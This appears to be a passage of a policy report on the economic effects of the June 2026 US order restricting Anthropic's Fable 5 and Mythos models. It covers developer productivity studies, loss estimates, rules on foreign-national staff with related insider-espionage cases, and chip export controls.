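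In this study, novices gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, the opposite of the 2024 result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a window, because software moves through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, and a developer can finish work already under way without help. That plausibly explains the difference. But a longer window also gives unrelated events more time to affect one country and not another, so the 6.4% is less clearly due to the ban than a sudden change in the first week would be. For a cutoff of two or three weeks, the four-week figure is still probably the better guide.

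None of these GitHub studies measured the effect of losing access to every model. GitHub Copilot remained available in Italy, as did Claude and Bard, which were new at the time, and anyone with a VPN (software that makes a user appear to be in another country) could still reach ChatGPT. The averages also include developers who had never used ChatGPT, so the people who relied on it probably lost more than 6.4%.

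Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore studied Italian companies' shares during the ban. In the industries most exposed to the technology, such as professional and scientific services, these shares returned 8.7% less on average than those of similar European companies. Newer and smaller Italian companies did about 7% worse than older and larger ones, which the researchers took as a sign that cheap AI had been helping small firms compete.

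The team also found that bid-ask spreads widened during the ban, most of all for companies with few professional investors, analysts or foreign shareholders. The spread is the difference between the highest price a buyer offers for a share and the lowest price a seller accepts. A wide spread makes trading expensive and often means that some traders know more than others. Jeremy Bertomeu, one of the researchers, argued that small investors had been using ChatGPT to gather and understand information about companies.

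An 8.7% fall in share prices is far too large to reflect one month of lost work. If exposed companies had lost 6.4% of their output for a month, they would have lost about half a percent of a year's output. Investors must have expected a longer ban or stricter rules to follow, or else something unrelated hit the same Italian companies that month. The share prices are therefore better evidence of how investors judge the risk of losing access than of what the ban cost.

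### What the June 2026 shutdown cost

The order against Anthropic created a similar experiment with much stronger models, and this time users lost only the newest ones. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used it to study programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can sign its work with the name of the model used. By searching GitHub for those signatures, Hua found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

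Hua's main measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers merged into the project within seven days. She compared how this share changed in the two groups when Fable 5 became unavailable and when it returned. This controls for lasting differences between the groups and for anything that affected both groups equally on a given day.

Fable 5 users switched almost completely to other models during the shutdown. Fable 5 was named on 82% of their signed pull requests before the shutdown and on less than 1% during it, when about three quarters named Opus 4.8. Their merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. They did not slow down either, with each developer opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0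 during the shutdown and 5.2 after it.

After the shutdown, only 27% of their signed pull requests named Fable 5. This may mean that many had found Opus 4.8 good enough, but Anthropic also limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 until 7 July and released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

Hua's measure would miss several kinds of loss:

- **Little room to improve.** Developers had merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week even before Fable 5 came out.
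- **No outside judge.** In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors themselves merged 95%, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied and says little about quality.
- **Thin coverage.** Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description that Hua searched.
- **No measure of difficulty.** A developer who put off the hardest job until July and did easy ones in June would look just as productive.

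She partly answered the first objection by looking at the rate of merges within one hour. It was about 75%, so it had plenty of room to rise, but it did not. The study therefore makes a large loss in everyday programming unlikely, but it cannot rule out losses on a few hard tasks.

Customers who spoke publicly mostly described losses in security. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the shutdown gave them less time before attackers caught up. On 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that its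 action had "taken the best models away from defenders".

The executives gave no figures, and they had an interest in getting the model back. Their complaint is plausible because the gap between models was much wider in hacking than in ordinary programming. Dataconomy reports that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on software flaws, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.8. A bank's security team that switched to Opus 4.8 would probably have missed flaws that Mythos 5 could turn into attacks.

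Public users of Fable 5 lost less of this ability because they never had all of it. Hua reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests difficult command-line work, Fable 5's safeguards handed 20% of its attempts over to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher than Opus 4.8 on that test.

The British MP Alistair Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off Fable 5 while researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it (CXM, 2026). The model had been public for three days, so few of these users can have built much on it, and they lost a trial more than a working tool. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy, so they had to bear any losses themselves.

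### How much the newest model adds

The June shutdown was short, so Hua checked the result against five ordinary upgrades in 2026 from one Claude model to its successor. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch, but the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. This comparison involves far more people than the one based on the shutdown, but it is weaker because the developers chose when to upgrade.

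Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly delegate work the older model can already do, so the newer model's ability to solve harder problems often goes unused. She cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Merali's experiment found more improvement between generations. A year of progress cut the time needed for analysis and writing by about 10.7%. For tasks that required several steps with other software, the cut was about 4.8%, too small to distinguish from zero.

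Merali also found that people using better models did not produce better work. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7. People using a model earned about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong, and those with the strongest models often made the model's answer worse. Users who don't get the full benefit of a new model also lose less when their access stops. This may change with agents that finish tasks without much human editing.

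Companies that make and buy the models report much larger gains. Dataconomy reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to migrate more than 50 million lines of code in a day. At the launch, Anthropic said early customers were getting more for their money because the model needed fewer attempts to finish a job, but The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* noted that nobody had measured this independently. Both claims may be true of large, difficult projects, but neither comes with a test of Opus 4.8 on the same work, which would show how much users lose when access stops.

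### Estimating the loss

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

**Loss = users × assisted hours per week × value per hour × lost productivity gain × weeks**

Assisted hours are the hours a person spends working with the model. The lost productivity gain is the percentage by which output per assisted hour falls when the user switches from the lost model to the best substitute.

Suppose that a million people use a model for 10 hours a week, that an hour of their work is worth $60, and that the cutoff lasts 2.5 weeks, about as long as the June order. These figures are illustrative and do not describe Fable 5's actual users. At these rates, users would do $600 million of assisted work a week, or $1.5 billion over the cutoff. The loss would be $75 million if the substitute is 5% worse and $375 million if it is 25% worse.

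| Fall in output per assisted hour | What would produce it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Losing the 2.4% gain in merged work that Hua estimated for an upgrade, which may be zero | $35 million |
| 5% | Losing about seven months of progress at Merali's rate | $75 million |
| 8% | Losing a year of progress | $120 million |
| 25% | Losing about three and a half years of progress | $375 million |
| 45% | Losing every model | $675 million |

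The result depends mostly on the productivity gap, the number researchers know least about. For everyday programming in June 2026, Hua's results suggest the values at the top of the table. A 25% gap would be believable for the few users who had work only the newest model could do, but hard to defend as an average for a million people.

The formula leaves out some factors that would reduce the loss. People catch up on work they postponed, as the participants in the Korean diary study planned to do. They also stop paying for the model, and Anthropic had planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 after 22 June. The substitute may also improve during a long cutoff. Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, scored 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5, so a user cut off from Fable 5 would have lost little in programming after that. In some cases the gap may even be negative,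 as it seems to have been for inexperienced Italian programmers in 2023.

The estimate also omits other losses. Users spend time switching, testing the substitute and looking for ways around the block. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers learned fewer new languages and reviewed less of each other's code, which may make them less productive for months. Users may also save the strongest model for their most valuable work, in which case $60 an hour is too low.

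Multiplying the hours lost by an average wage also doesn't work for security teams, because the harm from a cutoff does not grow steadily with those hours. A team that misses 10 hours with Mythos 5 may lose nothing, or it may leave open a flaw that an attacker finds the following week.

Users may also change their plans after access returns. A company that has lost access to a model has reason to keep a second supplier ready or avoid depending on the newest model, and this caution costs it money even if no further order comes. Anthropic treats the risk as continuing, and its share prospectus warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

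## Nationality rules and the AI workforce

The order of 12 June also applied to people who had helped build the two models. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the ban on foreign nationals included its own employees.

The ban applied to foreign workers in the United States through the deemed export rule. Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times, required a licence for any "deemed export" of the models to a "foreign person", wherever that person was. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco had asked Mythos 5 to debug a script, Anthropic would have been treated as exporting the model to Canada and, without a licence, would have risked criminal penalties.

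Export law treats green-card holders (permanent residents) as US persons, like citizens, rather than as foreign persons. In June, rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, could not use his own company's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that he has a green card and was exempt. Two researchers from the same country, working on the same project, could therefore have had different rights to use the models because one had got a green card sooner.

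An employer can apply for a licence. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Until they decide, the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work.

Anthropic's customers would have had the same duties. Greenberg Traurig warned them to look for foreign employees and contractors who used the models indirectly, for example through a coding tool that sent requests to Fable 5 in the background. Camille Stewart Gloster, the former cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could split security teams and slow their repairs, because many of their engineers are not US citizens.

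### What happened to Anthropic's foreign staff

Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, but the company's statement gave no number. These employees could still use older models such as Opus 4.8. The study of Fable 5 users on GitHub suggests that this was a reasonable substitute for programmers who only wanted help with code, but it could not replace Fable 5 for researchers whose job was to test that model. The government wanted Anthropic to repair the model's safeguards, yet a foreign safety engineer could not lawfully test the repair on the model.

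Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's second letter exempted these employees only for Mythos 5. For four days, the company's foreign engineers could therefore legally use Mythos 5 but not the version with more safeguards. Around the same time, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that some Anthropic employees still could not use the company's best models. The problem ended when the controls did, on 30 June.

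Just Security points out that the settlement covered only those two models, and that employing foreign staff raises an export-control question even when the model is uncontrolled. Before a release, developers test whether a model will explain how to make a chemical weapon or attack a network. A good answer may itself be controlled information, which a foreign national running the test would then have received.

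### What other developers obtained

The idea of excluding foreign staff predated the June letter. A source told CNN that officials had floated a ban on foreign nationals working on such models for the June executive order, but that it never reached a draft (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Just Security, citing the news site The Information, attributes the omission to industry pushback.

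After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports his message but does not mention any agreed terms. Kwon said that OpenAI was still working out what the action meant for the rest of the field.

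OpenAI's foreign staff seem to have been safer because the restriction the company accepted was a government request to limit which customers received GPT-5.6. Such a request creates no licence requirement, so it does not turn an employee's use of the model into a deemed export. The only written protection for foreign staff in the June correspondence is the exemption in Lutnick's second letter, which applied to one model and covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved partner organisations.

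### How many researchers come from abroad

Most commentators cite the count in the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by MacroPolo, the former research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The tracker samples researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and uses the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. The 2024 edition, based on papers from 2022, calls these researchers "top-tier", roughly the best fifth of the field.

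| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 papers | 2022 papers |
|---|---|---|
| At US institutions, first degree from the US | 31% | 37% |
| At US institutions, first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| All top-tier researchers working in the US | 59% | 42% |
| All top-tier researchers working in China | 11% | 28% |

By one count, 63% of top-tier researchers at US institutions took their first degree abroad, down from 69% three years earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that more than two-thirds trained abroad, which fits the earlier figure but not the later one.

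Secondary accounts have also misreported the tracker's figures. Just Security says that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences were educated in China, and that 72% of Chinese-educated researchers work at US institutions. In the tracker's 2024 edition, 38% is the share within US institutions only, and Chinese-educated researchers make up 47% of the whole top tier. If 42% of the top tier works in the United States and 38% of that group studied in China, Chinese-educated researchers in the United States make up 16% of the top tier. That is about a third of all Chinese-educated researchers in the top tier, not 72%.

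Just Security also cites a 2023 estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs at up to 70%, without naming a source, and conclude that a ban would lock out most of the labs' own engineers.

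That conclusion goes too far, because none of these figures shows how many researchers are foreign persons in the legal sense. Many who came as students now have green cards or citizenship. If 63% of a workforce were foreign-trained and half of that group had green cards or citizenship, a ban would exclude about 31% of the staff. The losses would still be severe, and they would fall mostly on younger researchers who had arrived recently.

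### Who stays and who stops coming

Most Chinese researchers already working in the United States have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 of the Chinese researchers who had been at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. It found that 87 were still at American universities or companies, through a trade war, a pandemic and several rounds of visa restrictions.

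By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Databases that infer moves from publications or online profiles tend to record recent moves late, so the longer trend deserves more weight than the one-year drop. The two findings are compatible, because a country can keep nearly all its experienced researchers for years after newcomers stop arriving. The damage would show only later, when there were too few people to replace those who retired or left.

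### What earlier restrictions did

The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It set out to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Over the same years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, investigated grant holders for similar reasons.

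Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* by comparing American life scientists who had worked with partners in China to those with partners elsewhere. Both groups faced the pandemic and changes in funding, so a gap that opened after 2018 is more likely to come from the investigations. The scientists with partners in China became less productive relative to the others, most clearly when the measure accounted for citations.

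*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. It found that 42% were afraid of conducting research and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though people who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the rise came from fear of prosecution and how much from China's growing research budgets.

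Visa limits offer cleaner evidence. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners, and the annual limit on new ones fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) compares multinational companies that had relied heavily on the visa with those that had relied on it less. It also uses the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which selected applications at random. Companies that lost visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. On average they added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each rejected visa, and the most international companies added about 0.9.

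In September 2025, President Trump set a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the same visa when the worker is outside the country. Glennon's results suggest that large companies will respond partly by hiring those workers abroad, while start-ups without foreign offices will more often go without them. The administration's AI plan offers little to offset this. Lawfare reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, when asked at an event about recruiting the best AI researchers, talked mainly about electricians and other skilled trades.

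The June order was probably harder on the developer than a visa limit would be. A company that can't bring an engineer to California can employ her in London instead. Under Lutnick's letter that would not have helped, because a foreign person needed a licence in either place. An engineer who wanted to work on a frontier model without a licence would have had to join a foreign developer. The order lasted 18 days, which was too short to show whether people would make that choice.

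The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar effect in federal research grants. When the government rejects a researcher for foreign affiliations rather than for a poor idea, the researcher still has the idea and has a new reason to seek funding abroad.

### The security case

The argument for excluding foreign nationals is that their home governments can put pressure on them, even if they are as honest as Americans. A government can threaten its citizens' relatives at home, take away their passports or prosecute them when they visit. A loyal employee may give in, and the employer may never learn of it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic also said that people using false identities had applied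 for jobs and would continue to do so.

The harm could also be permanent, because a thief can keep using stolen model weights or chip designs. An opinion article in Splice Today argues that the United States has spent years restricting Nvidia chips while requiring no security clearance for frontier AI work, and that China would never let an American lead model training at one of its top labs.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, while planning his own company in China, he took more than a thousand confidential files on the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to the Justice Department, he evaded Google's monitoring by copying text into a notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal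 account.

The allegations in a case at OpenAI are still unproven. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in the executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, for allegedly planting it. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he had no authority to attend meetings in that room and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag.

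Prosecutors later said that the OpenAI employee had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, and they alleged that he had ties to the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). He is presumed innocent, and his lawyer told Combs (2026) that he had come to the US with a dream (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*).

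### Is nationality a good screen?

An employer can check nationality from a passport in a day, but excluding people by nationality shuts out many innocent ones. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff, 800 of them foreign persons, and six of the staff would steal its secrets, five of them foreign. A ban on foreign persons would stop five thieves, exclude 795 honest employees and leave one thief in place. Even with 50 foreign thieves instead of five, 750 of the 800 excluded people would be honest.

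A ban on using models would also not have stopped the men in the known insider cases. Ding took files about chips and software, and Alfozan is accused of recording conversations. Only a ban on hiring foreign nationals would have stopped them, and the labs would lose a large part of their workforce under such a ban.

Foreign governments also recruit people who are not their citizens. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager and US resident born in Egypt, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had taken a luxury watch and large payments in return for private information about the kingdom's critics (Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022)). The data was not AI research, but a rule against Saudi nationals would not have excluded him. A rule based on passports would also fail to exclude an applicant with a convincing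 false identity.

Just Security argues for screening by access instead. Defence contractors and chip companies have long used technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may see what and under which conditions. US rules on arms exports already allow some foreign employees to handle controlled material if their employer checks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing ties to officials or business interests. For AI developers, Just Security proposes checks that become stricter as an employee's access grows:

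| What the employee can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test them for weapons and hacking ability | Review of foreign contacts |
| Copy the raw weights or switch off safeguards | Detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, modelled on security clearances |

Developers would apply the strictest check to Americans too. In the hypothetical lab, it might cover 50 people, few enough for the company to investigate each one properly. Just Security also recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

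Records like these can show what happened, but they do not always prevent it. According to the complaint, Alfozan had asked a workplace tool where executives' offices were before the recorder appeared. OpenAI found the device about two days after it was placed, but nothing in Kanchwala's account of the complaint suggests that those queries had raised an alarm. Ding got around Google's monitoring for about a year. Security clearance also fails at times. Aldrich Ames, an American CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

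The developers are building up these defences anyway. Constantin, drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for teams that monitor its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI group. None of these measures depends on nationality, so they would also slow down theft by Americans.

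Universities have had to solve the same problem with fewer resources. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) lists the rules introduced since 2018, which require academics to disclose all their research funding when they apply for federal grants and bar them from malign foreign talent programmes. These rules target undisclosed obligations, which a researcher of any nationality may have.

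Screening by access also raises legal problems. California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, requires employers that hire an outside investigator to tell the candidate about the inquiry and offer a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because employers do not want to give a counterintelligence report to a possible spy. The federal government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help AI companies, and listed personnel vetting among the possible forms of help.

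Vetting by role would still be hard to apply to researchers from China. Export rules let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of elite researchers trained abroad. US policy is to refuse them licences for technical data about weapons. Just Security proposes keeping them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work.

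## Chip controls, sellers' revenue and the buyer's response

The June order against Anthropic was too brief to show whether a restriction weakens the company that must obey it. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China for four years, long enough to test Nvidia's warning that such rules squander the American lead.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. One goal was to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Nvidia designed slower versions for China that stayed within the limits. The Bureau then revised the chip rules in October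 2023 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) and again in December 2024 (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). In 2025 the government began requiring export licences for the H20, the version Nvidia was then selling in China. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for its H20 inventory, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

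The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced worldwide licensing for chips and model weights and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, most other countries had caps on how many advanced chips they could import, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration dropped the rule that month, so no one could measure what the caps would have cost.

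The same administration then loosened the rules for China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales to case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers and require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

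In November 2026 the Bureau tightened the rules again, this time for rented compute. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from getting around the chip rules through data centres in third countries. The main provisions, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets them out, are:

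- **A threshold for rented compute.** Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share workloads as one system count together.
- **Five newly licensed countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the Bureau sees a risk that the chips will move on to China. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.
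- **A 90-day deadline.** Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

The new rule's licensing threshold is low; WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that an exporter must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customers, and that the Bureau will presume a violation if the data centre won't provide it. The new rule exempts compute that Chinese companies use only for recommending products or content, and it deletes the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

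### How lost sales could cost a lead

A chip designer spends billions of dollars before it sells its first chip, whether it goes on to sell one million or ten million. *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, bases its case against the controls on this fixed cost. It argues that American companies that lose sales in China earn less and have less to spend on research, while Chinese chipmakers gain those sales, spread their own costs over more chips, and invest the profit in the next generation.

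This argument holds only if the seller can't find other buyers for the same chips, cuts research when its income falls, and cuts it enough for a rival to catch up. Researchers have studied the first two conditions more closely than the third.

### American suppliers that lost a Chinese customer

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studies American companies whose Chinese customers were added to the Bureau's export lists. An American company needs a licence to sell controlled goods to a customer on the main list, and the Bureau usually refuses it. The economists collected the dates on which the Bureau listed Chinese companies and institutes, then used a database of supply relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to them.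 They compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had not lost a customer this way.

In the 20 days after a listing, the affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. That reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, and the combined value of all 156 by about $130 billion. These figures reflect investors' valuations, not lost sales.

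Investors were right to worry, because over the following three years the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar companies. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. The suppliers went further than the law required, ending 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell to listed companies or be listed themselves. In those three years, they did not make up for the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

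The suppliers in this study failed to find other buyers. The study doesn't show whether they cut research, because the economists did not measure it. The economists found no significant fall in capital spending, such as on buildings and equipment. They take this to mean that the controls forced short-term staff cuts but left the companies' long-term prospects largely intact.

The study provides limited evidence about AI chips because its share-price data end in 2022, so nearly all the listings came before the October 2022 controls, and because most of the listed customers were in telecommunications, transport and electronics. For the accounting results, the economists left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because their shares had reacted worse to a later listing than to the first. That probably raises the estimated average loss somewhat, although they report similar but noisier results with all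 the suppliers included.

### Does research fall when sales do?

The most widely quoted figures for lost research spending come from a model in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025). The model estimates what would happen if American chipmakers lost some or all of their sales in China, which were worth $77 billion in 2024. It assumes that they would keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research, the industry's ratio that year.

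| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost revenue in the first year | Lost research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion |

The amount in the last row would be a quarter of the industry's $56 billion research budget. ITIF also estimates that after five years American companies would have 38% of the world market instead of 48%.

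The research column is the revenue column multiplied by 17.7%, so the model assumes the link between revenue and research that critics of the controls need to prove. It also assumes that chips China doesn't buy go unsold. ITIF says that a total break with China is hypothetical. Its figure covers all semiconductors, including memory and the simple chips in cars, most of which the United States still allows companies to sell to China.

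Even on ITIF's assumptions, Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in the first year, while chipmakers in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion. That would hurt American companies, but it would not put China in the lead. However, ITIF allocates the gains by each country's market share in 2022, so its estimate doesn't account for how quickly China's industry could improve once it has the customers.

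CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares chip companies' research spending in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. It covers the 30 companies that were in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading chip companies, in September 2024. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the paper, used the companies' calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. Those companies raised their research spending by 68%, while the others raised theirs by 27%.

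He ran the same comparison for the Commerce Department's 2019 restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Both groups increased research spending by about 30%, and patent filings rose 21% among the affected companies and 12% among the rest. He could not compare patents after 2022 because patent offices publish applications only about 18 months after filing.

The growth in research budgets does not show that the controls helped research. ChatGPT came out weeks after the October 2022 controls, which hit companies making chips for AI data centres. As Schumacher says, these companies gained more from the AI boom than the others, so their research budgets might have grown even faster with China open to them. Choosing companies from a 2024 index also leaves out any that had shrunk too much to be in it. Investor calls are a poor source of bad news about research, because executives use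 them to reassure shareholders.

Still, the study shows that a company can spend more on research after losing much of a large market, if demand elsewhere grows fast enough. Its findings can be compatible with the New York Fed results because most suppliers in the Fed study had no such growth to make up for a lost customer.

### Nvidia without China

Nvidia sold almost no data-centre chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's investor call puts sales of the H20 chip at about $50 million and quotes the chief executive, Jensen Huang, as estimating the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia (2025) reported record revenue of $57.0 billion in the same quarter, 62% more than a year earlier.

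In August 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China. Its adjusted operating expenses, which include research, rose 54% in a year to $8.2 billion.

By Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year, China would have brought in $12.5 billion a quarter. If Nvidia had spent 8.6% of that on operating expenses, the same share as for its other revenue, its quarterly operating expenses would have been about $1.1 billion higher. They actually grew by $2.9 billion over the year. The real loss was probably smaller than Huang's estimate, partly because he had an interest in a high number. He also said in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of Nvidia's chips, and a company that sells everything it can make loses little when one customer disappears, because it can sell the same chips to others.

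That protection lasts only while other buyers are waiting. In the weeks after the November 2026 rule took effect, Leon reported in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their orders could not ship for now. Sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300 chips meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed deals may still go ahead once the licences arrive.

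Sellers have also restricted sales more than the rule requires, much as the suppliers in the New York Fed study did. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia said it would refuse chips only to cloud companies that rented more than half their capacity to Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* reports that sellers now refuse any cloud company that rents even part of its capacity to Chinese customers, although the rule allows access to the equivalent of about 760 H200s.

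### Beijing turns down the H200

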